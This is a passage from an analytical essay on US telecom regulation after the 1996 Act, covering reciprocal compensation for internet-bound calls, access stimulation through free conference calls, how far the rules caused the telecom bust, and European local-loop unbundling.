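In its April 2001 order, the FCC found that competitive carriers delivered on average eighteen times as much traffic as they originated, and several delivered more than forty times as much. They were billing about $2 billion a year in reciprocal compensation, 90 per cent of it for calls to internet providers. These figures came from the four largest incumbents, who wanted the payments to stop. But Focal, a competitive carrier, gave almost the same total for 2000, $1.98 billion, and the FCC noted that competitive carriers had not disputed the 90 per cent share.

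The FCC concluded that carriers were competing on their ability to shift costs to one another, when they should have been competing on quality and efficiency. It argued that if the fees had only covered costs, entrants would have had no reason to prefer internet providers to other customers, so the 90 per cent suggested a considerable margin. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a busy modem line receives far more minutes of calls than a household does, and internet providers would have dominated the billings even at a fair rate. The free service and the revenue sharing are better evidence, because a carrier can't afford to give its service away, or pay customers to take it, unless somebody else is paying more than the service costs.

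The California Public Utilities Commission at first took a different view. Its draft decision of November 2000, *Effects of Reciprocal Compensation Policies on Incentives to Promote Competition*, found no basis for the charge that entrants were merely collecting windfalls. The incumbents still served most households, so most calls to internet providers came from their customers, and some carrier had to deliver those calls. The commission also worried that without the fees, independent internet providers would depend on incumbents that owned competing internet businesses. It rejected the incumbents' claim that the fees kept entrants from serving households, because entrants had many other reasons to avoid that market.

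The Californians were right that a traffic imbalance proves little by itself, and the FCC agreed that nothing was inherently wrong with one. The entrants also provided a real service. But the draft does not explain why the caller's telephone company, rather than the internet provider, should pay the company that delivered the call. The internet provider had chosen that company and could have switched to a cheaper one.

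Entrants said, with some justification, that the incumbents had brought the problem on themselves by insisting on high fees in the first contracts. Representative Tom Bliley recalled at the House hearing that when Congress considered having each company bear its own costs, the local telephone companies had called the idea unfair. The FCC had also rejected that approach in 1996, except where traffic was roughly balanced, because it expected carriers to respond by seeking out customers who mostly made calls. That year it also warned that paging companies, which mostly receive calls, might generate traffic just to collect the fees, but it did not apply the warning to internet providers.

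The FCC doubted that lowering the fee to cost would solve the problem. Costs differ between carriers and between customers, so under any average rate, carriers would look for customers who were cheaper than average to serve. Even an accurate fee would let a carrier recover its whole cost from other companies and charge the internet provider nothing. Neither the provider nor its subscribers would then have any reason to care what the calls cost. This second problem seems to me decisive against a per-minute fee for traffic that flows only one way.

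### Falling caps, and a dissent

The solution the FCC favored was "bill and keep", under which each company charges its own customers for the calls they make and receive, and companies pay each other nothing. An entrant that served an internet provider would have to send the provider a bill. But carriers had signed contracts on the expectation of the fees, so the FCC chose to reduce them over three years:

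- The fee fell in steps to 0.07 cents a minute. The FCC took the caps from recent contracts and did not claim that they matched anyone's costs. A carrier with higher costs could charge its internet providers the difference.
- A growth limit restricted the number of minutes that could earn a fee. A carrier paid for 250 million minutes in the first quarter of 2001 could collect on 1.1 billion that year, and on 1.21 billion in each of the next two. Entrants had forecast growth of 7 to 10 per cent a year and incumbents about 40 per cent, so a limit of 10 per cent more or less took the entrants at their word.
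- Carriers often could not tell which calls went to internet providers, so the FCC presumed that any traffic above a ratio of three minutes delivered to one minute originated was internet traffic. If a carrier delivered 1.8 million minutes and originated 100,000, the caps applied to 1.5 million of them. Either side could try to rebut the presumption before the state commission.
- Carriers that entered a new market got no fee at all for internet calls.

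An incumbent could use the caps only if it offered to exchange its other local traffic at the same low rates. Incumbents received more calls from mobile networks than they sent to them. Without this condition, they could have paid entrants the low rate while collecting the higher rate from mobile companies.

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Harold Furchtgott-Roth* called the order "nationwide price regulation". Furchtgott-Roth accepted that the billings were large, but argued that Congress had told companies to set these fees by contract, under state supervision, and had allowed bill and keep only under specific conditions. He thought the simple answer was to renegotiate the contracts, and he blamed the FCC's own "pick-and-choose" rule for making this difficult. The rule let an entrant adopt terms from the incumbent's contracts with other carriers, so a carrier that agreed to a lower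 fee might then opt into the higher fee in another carrier's contract. The FCC evidently saw this risk, because as soon as the order was published, it barred carriers from adopting existing fees for internet calls.

Negotiation was bringing the fees down. Level 3's rate with Verizon fell from 0.3 cents in 1999 to between 0.12 and 0.15 cents in 2001, and its contract with SBC set an average rate of 0.07 cents for 2002, equal to the FCC's final cap. This supports Furchtgott-Roth's view, though companies negotiated these rates after the FCC had warned in 1999 that the fees might not last. The FCC thought negotiation was too slow, and said entrants had also promised in 1999 that the next round of contracts would fix the problem.

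Furchtgott-Roth also correctly predicted more litigation. In 2002 a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's legal reasoning but left the caps in place while the agency found a better justification. The FCC produced one in November 2008, under a court order, and the appeals court accepted it in 2010. Litigation was still going on in 2011, when Berzon's court held that the caps applied between two entrants. In that case, Pac-West had delivered more than 115 times as much traffic from AT&T as it had sent back.

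On the line in the example, the final cap cut income by 77 per cent from the 1999 rate, with the same calls. By the test of holding demand constant, a large part of this business depended on the fee. The caps and the move to broadband together ended it. Broadband involves no telephone call, and in 2004 the FCC cited customers' move to it when it dropped the growth limit and the rule for new markets. Without the caps, the payments would still have dwindled, though probably several years later and after the incumbents had paid out much more.

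### Free conference calls

The caps covered only calls to internet providers, and long-distance companies still paid local companies per-minute access charges. Regulators had traditionally kept these charges above cost to hold down the price of local service, according to the FCC's *Developing a Unified Intercarrier Compensation Regime* (2001). A long-distance company could not shop around, because normally only one local company served the person being called. The US delegation's paper for the OECD, *Overview of the Regulation of Pricing for Access and Interconnection* (2001), mentions complaints that entrants were charging more than incumbents for access, and in 2001 the FCC began to limit what entrants could charge.

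Rural companies could still charge high rates because they had few calls over which to spread the cost of a network. Suppose a rural company needs $100,000 a year from access charges and expects two million minutes of calls, so it charges 5 cents a minute. It then signs up a free conference-call service that brings in another twenty million minutes. The company now collects $1.1 million, and the extra calls cost it very little to deliver. It can give the conference service half of the extra million and keep the rest. People who join the calls pay nothing beyond their usual long-distance plan, and their long-distance companies pay the access charges.

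The FCC calls this practice access stimulation. When it took up the problem in 2011, it cited Verizon's estimate that the practice cost long-distance companies $330 million to $440 million a year. Verizon expected bills of $66 million to $88 million for about two billion minutes in 2010, or 3.3 to 4.4 cents a minute, roughly fifty times the cap on internet calls. Verizon was one of the companies paying, so its estimate may be high.

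Under the 2011 order, the FCC presumed that a local company was stimulating traffic if it shared revenue with a service such as a conference line and either took in three times as many long-distance minutes as it sent out or more than doubled its traffic in a year. Such a company had to lower its rates. More importantly, the FCC began to move the whole system to bill and keep. It phased out the charge for the last step of a call, at the local switch, by 2017 for larger companies and 2020 for smaller ones. Rural networks still had to be paid for, and local companies recovered part of the lost money through a new monthly charge on their own customers and from a subsidy fund.

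After the fee for the last step was gone, long-distance companies still had to pay for much of the switching and carriage that brought a call to the local switch. Carriers therefore routed conference calls to remote places that were expensive to reach, and the companies along the route collected the fees. In 2019 the FCC estimated that these schemes cost $60 million to $80 million a year. The problem had probably become much smaller, though the comparison with Verizon's earlier estimate is rough.

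In 2019 the FCC made the local company that attracts the traffic pay for bringing it there. As under bill and keep, whoever chooses an expensive route pays for it. The FCC also added tests based on traffic ratios alone, which catch companies that share no revenue or hide that they share it. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2021. Some carriers then placed an internet-telephone provider between themselves and the conference service, so that on paper the calls no longer ended with their own customers. In 2023 the FCC extended its rules to cover that arrangement.

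## How much of the telecom bust the rules caused

Most of the new local telephone companies failed in the few years after 2000, along with long-distance carriers and some of their suppliers. Some critics of the 1996 Act blame the FCC's rules for the whole collapse, as well as for generous rents and lopsided fees. The figures people quote in this argument measure very different things.

### What the loss figures count

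Some 300 competitive carriers were worth $87 billion in 1999, and 200 were worth $4 billion in 2002. These are the usual figures for the entrants. They come from a study by Darby, Eisenach and Kraemer, and Lehman (2003) repeats them in a review of the book *CLEC*. They measure share value, though most of the 300 had no listed shares. *Consumers benefit from local competition* (2000), a statement in praise of the Act, counted 333 competitive carriers but attributed almost the same total, $86.4 billion, to 35 of them. Before the Act, nine carriers were listed, with a total value of $3.1 billion. So the $83 billion lost by 2002 was about what the stock market had added in the four years after 1996, though part of that was money the companies had raised and spent.

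Litan (2002) estimates in *The Telecommunications Crash* that entrants spent over $60 billion on building between 1996 and 2001, out of more than $500 billion that the whole telecom sector invested in the five years after the Act. Lehman writes that investments in entrants were worth six cents on the dollar by 2002. If the six cents is the $4 billion divided by the money invested, investors put in about $67 billion, which is close to Litan's figure for entrants.

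Litan (2002) and Starr (2002), in *The Great Telecom Implosion*, both put the whole sector's losses at about $2 trillion in market value and half a million jobs. Michael Powell, then chairman of the FCC, was more cautious and called the $2 trillion "reported". *Sending the Right Signals* (Hazlett, Bazelon and colleagues, 2004) estimates that between March 2000 and July 2004, telecom service companies lost $760 billion of market value and equipment makers lost $944 billion. The entrants' $83 billion is about a twentieth of that combined loss. The sector's annual capital spending fell 58 per cent, from $132 billion in 2000 to $56 billion in 2003.

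### Wasted capital and lost share value

Capital misallocation means putting money, labour and equipment into a use that yields less than another available use would have. Starr contrasts this with "paper" losses, which are falls in share prices. The two can differ a great deal. Suppose a company raises $100 million and spends it on a network, and its shares are worth $500 million at the height of the boom. The company then fails, and a buyer takes the network for $10 million. Shareholders have lost $490 million from the peak, but the company used up only $100 million of labour and materials. If the network then provides service worth $40 million to its new owner and customers, the waste is $60 million.

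Something like this happened to long-distance fibre, on a much larger scale. Global Crossing used $15 billion of financing to build a worldwide network, and Sidak (2003), in *The Failure of Good Intentions*, calculates that an offer made for the company in early 2003 valued it at $406.5 million. But the cables still worked, and the price of a fast link between Los Angeles and New York fell from $1.8 million a year in 2000 to $194,000 in 2002, according to Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil*. US LEC, a competitive carrier in North Carolina, expanded across eleven states partly by leasing such capacity cheaply. Some of what the owners lost therefore went to their customers, so the $2 trillion is a poor measure of waste. The $60 billion is the most the entrants could have wasted by building.

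### Where the money went

No one has divided the $500 billion completely, and the amounts below overlap in places.

| Use of the money | Amount | Did the leasing or call-fee rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants' local networks | Over $60 billion, 1996–2001 | Often: many entrants leased lines or collected call fees |
| DSL firms | Probably included in the line above | Yes: they leased the incumbents' lines |
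| Long-distance fibre | About $90 billion | No |
| Cable companies' upgrades | About $60 billion in five years | No |
| European mobile licences | Record auction prices in 2000 | No |
| Equipment makers' loans | Unknown; they paid for networks counted above | Only through the borrowers |

Most of the glut was in long-distance fibre, where regulators did not set lease prices. Litan reports that carriers were using no more than 2 per cent of the new long-distance capacity in North America. That figure exaggerates the waste, since a company already digging a trench can add spare strands cheaply. Better equipment also multiplied the capacity of each strand, from two channels of light in early systems to more than a hundred within a few years, so a network that looked the right size when planned could be far too large by the time it opened.

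The payments mobile companies made for European "third generation" licences transferred money from shareholders to governments. They used up no labour or materials, so they were not in themselves a misallocation. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent carriers the money to buy their products, and lost both the loans and the customers when the carriers failed. Counting these loans as well as the networks they paid for would count the same spending twice.

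Unbundling was most clearly necessary for investment in firms selling DSL (digital subscriber line), which carries fast internet traffic over ordinary telephone wires. These firms put their own equipment at the end of lines leased from incumbents. NorthPoint, one of the largest, sold its service wholesale to internet providers. Crandall and Sidak (2002) describe its failure in *Is Structural Separation of Incumbent Local Exchange Carriers Necessary for Competition?* After the internet bubble burst, about 30 per cent of NorthPoint's clients fell behind on their bills, and it had to cut its reported revenue for one quarter from $30 million to $24 million. Verizon then cancelled a deal to buy into the company, and NorthPoint had not looked for other financing. AT&T bought the network in March 2001 on condition that NorthPoint first suspend service to its 100,000 or so customers. The networks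 of NorthPoint and its rival Rhythms sold for under $50 million each. NorthPoint's business depended on the right to lease lines, but it failed because its clients didn't pay their bills and Verizon withdrew.

### Leasing came too late

Entrants leased little before the bust, which is evidence against cheap leasing as its cause. According to the Brookings Institution's *The 1996 Telecom Act Three Years Later*, entrants had 4.3 million lines in the third quarter of 1998, or 2.4 per cent of the local total. At least 2.5 million of these were plain resale, and only about 250,000 used the incumbents' unbundled lines. Two carriers that had been in business before the Act controlled about a fifth of the 4.3 million. *Telecommunications*, a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, found that incumbents still held about 97 per cent of the local market that December.

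The leased platform hardly existed before 1999, and its steepest discounts came after share prices peaked in March 2000. Crandall and Sidak list 24 notable failures between May 2000 and January 2002. In December 2002 Litan wrote that the conditions for real competition through leasing had existed in practice for only "several months", because the incumbents had spent years challenging the rules in court. Litan wanted to keep those rules, which gave him a reason to argue that they had not yet been properly tried, but the line counts support him.

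The platform also needed little capital. If platform carriers spent $150 to win each customer and had to win each of their 16 million lines twice because people kept leaving, they would have spent $4.8 billion, most of it after the crash. The entrants that had lost the most by then were firms that had built their own networks.

Low rents for the incumbents' lines can't explain the collapse of Teligent, which hardly needed those lines. It reached customers by radio, through antennas on their buildings. Its shares fell from nearly $100 to 56 cents in the fourteen months before it filed for bankruptcy in May 2001. Crandall and Sidak blame its failure on entering too many cities at once with borrowed money.

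### How the rules could still have misdirected money

The timing rules out large losses from platform leasing itself, but investors act on what they expect. In Litan's summary, the incumbents argued that the FCC promised entrants such a good deal that it emboldened too many of them, and their bankers, to spend far too much. The policy analyst Solveig Singleton, quoted by Gerena, thought regulators had repeatedly told investors that they would protect weak competitors. Robert Atkinson and Eli Noam of Columbia University argued more mildly that the Act gave investors a feeling of certainty by moving power from the states to Washington, which led them to provide large amounts of cheap capital.

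*Who Killed Telecom?* (Gasman 2005) goes furthest in blaming the rules. Gasman, an industry analyst writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the FCC was determined to crowd as many firms as possible into the market and that the bust followed when there were too many. But his chart shows shipments of telecom equipment taking off before the Act passed. He suggests the market was anticipating deregulation. It may have been, but the internet and mobile telephones were growing too, and nobody in 1994 could have been responding to lease prices that the FCC announced in 1996.

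The idea that an expectation of cheap leasing led to too much building is also odd, since a company that expects to rent cheaply has less reason to build. It could still be true if entrants bought switches and hired sales staff in, say, thirty cities because they expected to reach the customers there over leased lines. Lehman's account of *CLEC*, a book by an industry insider named McDermott, gives some support to this. Business plans promised investors 15 per cent of the market by the third year, and many plans for the same cities seem to have used that number, although seven such companies would have needed 105 per cent of the customers. DSL service then ran into trouble when the incumbents did not provide the lines. Still, Lehman lists as an open question whether regulators led investors to think that entrants were guaranteed success, and nobody appears to have measured this.

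The fees for receiving calls, known as reciprocal compensation, are better documented. Focal earned more than 80 per cent of its 1997 revenue from them. Crandall and Sidak argue that it designed its network around the fees and leased all of its access lines, which left it with little to offer other customers. Lehman cites FCC figures of $13.2 billion for all entrants' revenue in 2000, including $8.5 billion from local service. Entrants billed about $2 billion in reciprocal compensation, or 15 per cent of their total revenue. If investors supplied capital in proportion to revenue, the fees attracted about $9 billion of the $60 billion.

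That estimate could be wrong in either direction. The fees mattered more in the early years, when companies used their growth to raise their first money. But part of each fee paid for real work, and investors learned to discount the income. Focal had cut its dependence on the fees to 30 per cent by 2000, but its shares still fell by 80 per cent in the first half of that year. When Intermedia, another entrant, lowered its revenue forecast because it expected smaller fees, its shares lost 14 per cent in a day. Crandall and Sidak also compared 37 listed entrants and found, to their surprise, that those relying on the fees did not earn noticeably more revenue from their capital than the others.

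The same comparison found that entrants with their own networks earned more revenue per dollar of capital than those that leased or resold. This is surprising because a firm that rents should need less capital. If the result is right, money invested in leasing was less productive. The paper draws on a report that Crandall wrote for SBC, one of the Bell companies, and the comparison cannot show whether leasing weakened firms or weak firms chose to lease.

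Finally, the rules may have led established companies to invest too little. Hazlett and colleagues, who wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, estimate that regulation reduced capital spending by more than $20 billion among established companies and by another $2 billion to $3.5 billion among entrants. Such underinvestment would also be a misallocation, but it would make a glut smaller. Sidak, whom several telecom companies had retained, explains the "puzzle" of excess capacity alongside discouraged investment by arguing that companies overinvested in unregulated long-distance networks and underinvested in regulated local ones. On that account, the glut arose where the leasing rules did not apply. His evidence that entrants built little locally is weak, though, because he relies on the low sale prices of the DSL networks, which could be far below what the networks had cost to build.

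It is also not clear that established companies held back much during the boom. Incumbents' capital spending rose between 1995 and 2001. Cable companies spent $60 billion, about as much as all the entrants, although the money went mainly into television and internet access, and few cable companies offered telephone service. Starr also points out that about 80 per cent of households could buy broadband in 2002 but only 10 per cent had, which suggests that weak demand was a bigger problem than a lack of networks.

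The rules did cost money directly. Membership of the Federal Communications Bar Association, the professional body for telecom lawyers, grew by 73 per cent between 1994 and 1998. Sidak estimates that its members cost at least $340 million a year, assuming each earned $100,000. Much of this must have been spent on complying with the rules, which took skilled people away from other work, but the total is about a quarter of one per cent of the sector's capital spending in 2000.

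### What else went wrong

Sidak puts much of the blame on false forecasts of internet traffic. From 1996, executives at WorldCom and its subsidiary UUNet claimed that traffic was doubling about every hundred days. At that rate it would grow more than twelvefold in a year and nearly two-thousandfold in three. Andrew Odlyzko, a researcher at AT&T, published data in 1998 showing growth of 70 to 150 per cent a year, or 5- to 16-fold in three years. A network built for three years of growth at the claimed rate would have been almost empty at the rates Odlyzko found.

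Sidak thinks rival carriers were reasonable to believe WorldCom's traffic figure, because traffic data were secret and WorldCom ran more than a third of the internet's main long-distance links. Gasman objects that Odlyzko's figures were public and people ignored them. Both can be right, since people readily accept and repeat a false number when they want it to be true. Vice President Al Gore and two FCC chairmen repeated WorldCom's claim, so the government helped mislead investors, but through speeches and reports rather than its leasing rules.

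WorldCom's accounting fraud came to light too late to explain the crash. In June 2002, when the company admitted to misstating $3.8 billion, its shares had already fallen to 83 cents and all 24 failures on Crandall and Sidak's list had happened. Fraud probably prolonged the boom. Starr describes companies selling each other the right to use their networks so that each could book, say, $150 million of revenue, though neither had gained any.

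Many writers stress the role of easy money. Wall Street firms had earned $7 billion in fees since 1995 by raising capital for telecom companies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Crandall and Sidak quote. The chief executive of Allegiance, one of the more successful entrants, said that in 1999 and early 2000 no business plan was too weak to get funding. In 2000 the entrants raised their capital spending by 39 per cent, while revenue from the networks they were adding reportedly rose by 11 per cent. McDermott describes carriers that kept records by hand and never billed some of their customers.

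The entrants blamed obstruction by the Bell companies. *The Bells Caused The Current Financial Recession* (Kushnick 2001), a piece of advocacy, is the most extreme version of this argument, blaming the Bells for the downturn in the whole economy. Starr and Litan make the more modest point that the Bells used lawsuits to delay their rivals. Crandall and Sidak reject the obstruction explanation because some entrants, including Allegiance, grew while relying partly on leased lines. But the growth of some firms does not prove that delay hurt none of the others. Obstruction probably delayed many entrants' revenue, which is dangerous for a company in debt, but it cannot explain Teligent's failure or the collapse in long-distance prices.

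Starr mainly attributes the bust to an older pattern. Networks are expensive to build and cheap to use, so rival owners cut prices until most of them fail. More than fifty American telegraph companies were competing in 1851, and by 1866 Western Union had a national monopoly. Crandall and Sidak likewise note that deregulating trucking and airlines led to a wave of entry and then of bankruptcies. Neither industry had anything like the leasing rules.

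### How much to attribute to the rules

The best evidence that the rules did not cause the whole bust is that it was worldwide. Robert Crandall, a persistent critic of the leasing rules, describes in a 2005 Brookings Institution book how telecom shares soared and crashed throughout the developed world, and how British Telecom and France Telecom expanded too fast and had to retreat. Other countries adopted American-style leasing rules later and usually in a weaker form. Crandall concludes that the Act "simply exacerbated a turmoil that seemed bound to occur".

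*Telecom Act Spurred Investment* reports a much larger estimate of the Act's effect, from a research group that defends the Act. The group, the Phoenix Center, calculated that the Act added $267 billion of investment from 1996 to 2001. If so, the Act would also be responsible for a good deal of the idle fibre. But the Center got its figure by subtracting a forecast of $305 billion from actual investment of $572 billion, which attributes to the Act all the investment the forecast missed, including investment driven by the internet boom.

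The answer also depends on which part of the law is blamed. Congress opened local markets to competition, and without that far fewer entrants would have been around to lose money. In this broad sense the Act caused most of the entrants' losses, as airline deregulation caused the failure of new airlines. The claim of regulatory arbitrage is narrower and covers only the money invested because of regulated rents and fees.

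A reasonable estimate is that the rules misdirected between $5 billion and $20 billion of the entrants' $60 billion, or 1 to 4 per cent of what the whole sector invested. On this estimate, the call fees account for the largest identifiable part and the DSL firms for much of the rest. The conclusion that platform leasing did not cause the bust is firm, because the dates do not fit and there were busts abroad too. The fees probably had an effect, but its size is a guess based on revenue shares. The upper end of the range depends on how many investors put money into entrants because they expected regulators to look after them, and there is almost no evidence about that, only opinion.

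## Which features of the American rules made the outcome worse

The American record alone cannot show whether forced leasing was a bad idea or the United States carried it out badly, because every state worked under the same Act. European governments tried much the same policy under a European Union regulation of 2000, which made incumbents lease their local lines to rivals. Europe kept that duty after the FCC had cut back its own.

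### Britain and France

A British broadband entrant could use the network of BT, the incumbent, in two ways. With "bitstream" access, BT ran the connection and the entrant sold it under its own brand, rather like an American reseller. With local loop unbundling, the entrant rented only the copper wire and put its own equipment in BT's exchange. This cost about £100,000 per exchange, which the entrant could not recover if it left.

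Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2014), in *Unbundling the incumbent*, used the British regulator's data on all 5,587 exchanges to follow what entrants did.

| | End of 2005 | End of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges with at least one entrant's equipment | 12% | 36% |
| Telephone lines with broadband | 36% | 63% |
| Broadband customers of entrants with their own equipment | 2% | 38% |
| Broadband customers of entrants using bitstream | 41% | 15% |
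| Broadband customers of BT | 26% | 25% |
| Broadband customers of cable | 31% | 22% |

The last four rows are shares of all broadband customers. Entrants equipped the big exchanges first, so the 36 per cent of exchanges they had equipped served about 85 per cent of telephone lines. Over four years most of the entrants' business moved from BT's service to their own equipment. Congress had hoped for roughly the same in America, but there the leased share of entrants' lines rose. These figures imply that the average British entrant had about 1,000 customers in each exchange it equipped, so it had sunk roughly £100 per customer.

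The big exchanges were mostly in towns, where more people might have bought broadband anyway. To allow for this, Nardotto and colleagues compared each exchange with itself over time, and separately modelled which exchanges entrants would find worth equipping. Both methods showed that entry sped up the spread of broadband in the early years but made no difference to total take-up once the market matured. Entry did raise speeds, but only for the entrants' own customers. In a million speed tests from 2009, BT's customers had no faster connections in exchanges with entrants than elsewhere, so there is no sign that competition pushed BT to improve. Nardotto and colleagues had no data on prices and could not say whether customers gained overall. A research chair sponsored by Orange, one of BT's rivals, helped fund the work.

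Britain's better result was partly due to timing. By the end of 2005 more than a third of British telephone lines already had broadband, and the main entrants were established businesses: the telephone company TalkTalk, the satellite broadcaster Sky, and the mobile operators O2 and Orange. NorthPoint, which had put the same kind of equipment on leased American lines five years earlier, depended on internet providers that stopped paying their bills. But the rules also differed. In 2005 BT agreed to put its local network into a separate division, Openreach, and Nardotto and colleagues report no complaints of discrimination against entrants after that, whereas American entrants complained constantly that the Bells were slow to hand over lines.

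British entrants replaced the electronics but not the wire. In France, one firm, Free, went further. It began selling broadband over leased lines for €29.99 a month in 2002, soon included telephone calls and television in the price, and later laid its own fibre and opened a mobile network. A single firm is weak evidence about a rule, though. Most of Free's early competitors had the same leasing rights but merged or sold out, and nobody knows what Free would have built if leasing had been more expensive.

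### The ladder of investment

European regulators had a theory of this progression, which the economist Martin Cave called the "ladder of investment". *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Grajek and Röller 2012) sets out the theory and the main objections to it. The regulator first sets a low access price, so that an entrant can win customers and learn the market without building much. It then raises the price while equipment gets cheaper, until owning costs less than renting and the entrant builds. The regulator can repeat this at each rung, from reselling a finished service to renting the bare wire to laying a new one.

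At each rung, an entrant's decision to invest depends on the difference between two prices. A British entrant sank £100 per customer. If bitstream cost £4 a month more than renting the wire and running the equipment (the monthly figures are invented), the entrant would recover its £100 in 25 months. If the regulator narrowed the difference to £2, recovery would take 50 months, and many customers would have left by then. The American rules probably made this mistake by setting the regulated rent for switches too low. An entrant that bought its own switch therefore saved little, and it also had to arrange a hot cut for every customer.

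The economist David Sappington objects that an entrant's choice between renting and building may not depend much on the access price. A firm with its own network can serve one more customer at almost no cost, so it has a stronger reason to cut prices than a firm that pays rent on every line. An entrant may therefore accept a rent above cost because renting keeps retail prices up for all the firms.

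Marc Bourreau and Pinar Doğan showed that an incumbent free to set its own access price would do the opposite of what the ladder requires. It would charge a prohibitive price while nobody could afford to build, then lower the price as building became cheaper to keep entrants renting. A regulator following the ladder has to raise the price just when the incumbent would like to cut it, and the entrants will certainly object too. American regulators never reached the stage of raising the price. They kept cutting rents until the courts ended the platform, so the American failure is little evidence of whether that stage works. The British success is little evidence either, because without price data it is impossible to tell whether rising prices pushed the entrants up the ladder or faster speeds attracted them.

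### Twenty countries, and five

Grajek and Röller studied more than 70 telephone companies in 20 European countries from 1997 to 2006. They scored each country by which of five access measures, such as full unbundling and bitstream, it had adopted, and measured investment by the change in each company's physical assets. Where access rules were stronger, incumbents and the average entrant invested less. Entrants as a group invested more, because there were more of them, but not enough to make up for the drop among incumbents. Grajek and Röller estimated the total loss at €16.4 billion over the ten years. That averages about €82 million a year per country, compared with €2.35 billion in assets for the average incumbent.

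Deutsche Telekom, the German incumbent, supported the study and its data collection. Grajek and Röller found a significant effect only after a statistical correction for the fact that regulators respond to investment. The correction is reasonable in principle, but it uses factors such as a government's politics and its neighbours' rules to stand in for the country's own choice of rules, and those factors could be related to investment in other ways. The score also counts the rules a country had but not the prices it set. A country with high rents and one with very low rents could have the same score, so the study cannot show whether low rents did more harm than high ones.

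Their more useful finding is that regulators made access easier where incumbents had invested more, while investment by entrants had no such effect. An incumbent that foresees this will build less. Grajek and Röller cite a similar pattern in America, where Robert Crandall found that states in which the incumbents had spent more between 1996 and 1999 had lower rents in 2002. Willig found that low rents went with high investment by incumbents, but the investment may have come first there too.

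Jerry Hausman and Gregory Sidak compared Canada, Germany, New Zealand, Britain and the United States in 2005 and concluded, in Grajek and Röller's summary, that mandatory unbundling had failed to spur investment by incumbents or entrants. They used case histories rather than statistics. For Britain, at least, they wrote too early. The share of British broadband customers with entrants that had their own equipment rose from 2 per cent at the end of 2005 to 38 per cent four years later.

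### American networks that nobody had to share

In America, the local telephone monopolies, known as the Bells, lost their customers to mobile and cable companies, which were building their own networks and did not need to lease the Bells' wires. Nuechterlein and Shelanski (2025), in *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy*, point out that nearly every household had a landline in 1996 and only about a quarter have one now.

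The FCC did regulate the mobile companies, as Reed Hundt, its chair from 1993 to 1997, describes in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (2026), edited by Mark Jamison. It sold radio spectrum by auction and capped how much one firm could buy, so that each area would have at least five competitors. It later set the fee for connecting a mobile call to a landline at about a tenth of a cent a minute. It left retail prices alone. It also overrode a California rule that would have made mobile companies sell service to middlemen, because under that rule somebody would have had to set the price. A new mobile company got cheap access to everyone with a telephone, but it had to build its own network to earn anything.

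This comparison has limits. People wanted a telephone they could carry, and would probably have given up landlines whatever the leasing rules were. The growth of mobile and cable shows that competition could come without forced leasing, but not that leasing did harm. Competition without leasing also depended on a second wire into the home. Cable reached nearly every American home, but only about half of British homes, and it had not expanded in Britain since the 1990s. The European Commission reported in 2007 that around 80 per cent of the European Union's local lines faced no competing network. The case for leasing was much stronger in Europe, because a regulator who relied on competition between networks would have left most households with one supplier for a long time.

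### Six features of the American rules

The American experience and comparisons with other countries suggest six features of the rules that could have made the outcome worse. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

1. **A price set apart from the owner's real cost.** For call fees the evidence is strong, because companies that negotiated freely settled on rates far below the early ones. For leased lines it is mixed: switches were probably too cheap, and nobody has established the right price for the whole platform. European regulators generally let incumbents recover their costs plus a reasonable return, and Grajek and Röller still found that access rules reduced investment. If they are right, an accurate price takes away the arbitrage but not all of the discouragement to build.

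2. **An entitlement with no expiry date and no duty to build.** American entrants rented more as time went on. When the right to the platform ended, AT&T left many markets instead of moving its customers to its own switches. An earlier end date would therefore have limited the arbitrage, but it might not have produced more networks. British entrants invested because their own equipment gave them a faster product to sell. That a duty to build would have helped American entrants is an assertion, and none of these studies tests it.

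3. **Income drawn from rivals instead of customers.** This has the best support of the six. Carriers that collected fees for receiving calls gave service away to attract more calls, income fell when regulators cut the fee, and the same behaviour returned with free conference calls. Hundt sees the early fees differently. He says the FCC allowed them partly because they subsidised internet access, and that the Bells had set them too high. The subsidy did help people to get online cheaply, but it also paid carriers according to the minutes they attracted, and it went on long after Hundt had left.

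4. **Legal categories tied to old technology.** Categories produced arbitrage whenever two similar calls had different prices, as rural conference lines showed after the FCC had capped the fees for calls to internet providers. There is much less evidence for the broader claim that categories held back innovation. The FCC's old distinction between telephone service and computer services kept the early internet free of telephone regulation, which Jamison himself describes as an unintended benefit.

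5. **Many deciders, and nine years of unsettled rules.** State commissions, the FCC and the courts all shaped the leasing rules, and they kept changing them until the end of 2004. Three of the FCC's orders ran to 1,575 pages and 6,770 footnotes, by Adam Thierer's count in the same volume. It is reasonable to think that this delayed investment, and Grajek and Röller's finding that regulators change the terms after a company has invested gives the idea some support. But no study has separated the cost of uncertainty from the cost of the rules themselves.

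6. **Permission granted on procedural showings.** A Bell company could win approval to sell long distance before it had lost many local customers. Hundt says the FCC chose not to wait until AT&T had actually won some share of them. He also believes that the Bells accepted free use of their lines by internet providers because they knew the FCC would otherwise keep them out of long distance. Like the lower rents that the Bells conceded, this suggests that a permission turns into a bargaining chip. The idea that customers lost by it rests on assertion, since entrants' leased lines increased while the Bells were seeking approval.

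The first and third features often occur together, and the call fees had both. A wrong price matters most when a company can increase the number of units it is paid for without persuading anyone to buy them. A platform carrier with an equally generous margin still had to find households willing to buy telephone service and compete with other carriers for them.

### What worked

The same Act contained rules that worked well, such as number portability, which lets customers keep their telephone number when they change company. Carriers had to upgrade their networks to route calls correctly, but Nuechterlein and Shelanski judge that the benefits far outweighed the cost. The FCC extended the right to mobile telephones and to moves between mobile and landline. Number portability gives an entrant nothing to resell, and a company gains from it only when a customer switches, so the gap *g* in the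 profit condition is zero.

Entry rights had a similar advantage. For most of the twentieth century, states and cities gave one company the exclusive right to serve each area. Under the 1996 Act, they could no longer prohibit anyone from offering telephone service. Jamison and Thierer both dislike most of the FCC's work on the Act but count the removal of legal barriers as a success.

Interconnection, the duty to exchange calls with a rival's network, was essential. Nuechterlein and Shelanski give the example of a town in 1900 with two telephone companies that did not connect, one with 80 per cent of the lines. Almost everyone would choose the larger company, however poor its service, because most of the people they wanted to call were on it. But companies usually charge for interconnection, and in the late 1990s those charges created the call-fee business. The duty worked best where the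 fee was very low, as it was for mobile companies, or where traffic was about equal in both directions.

### What 1996 teaches about AI

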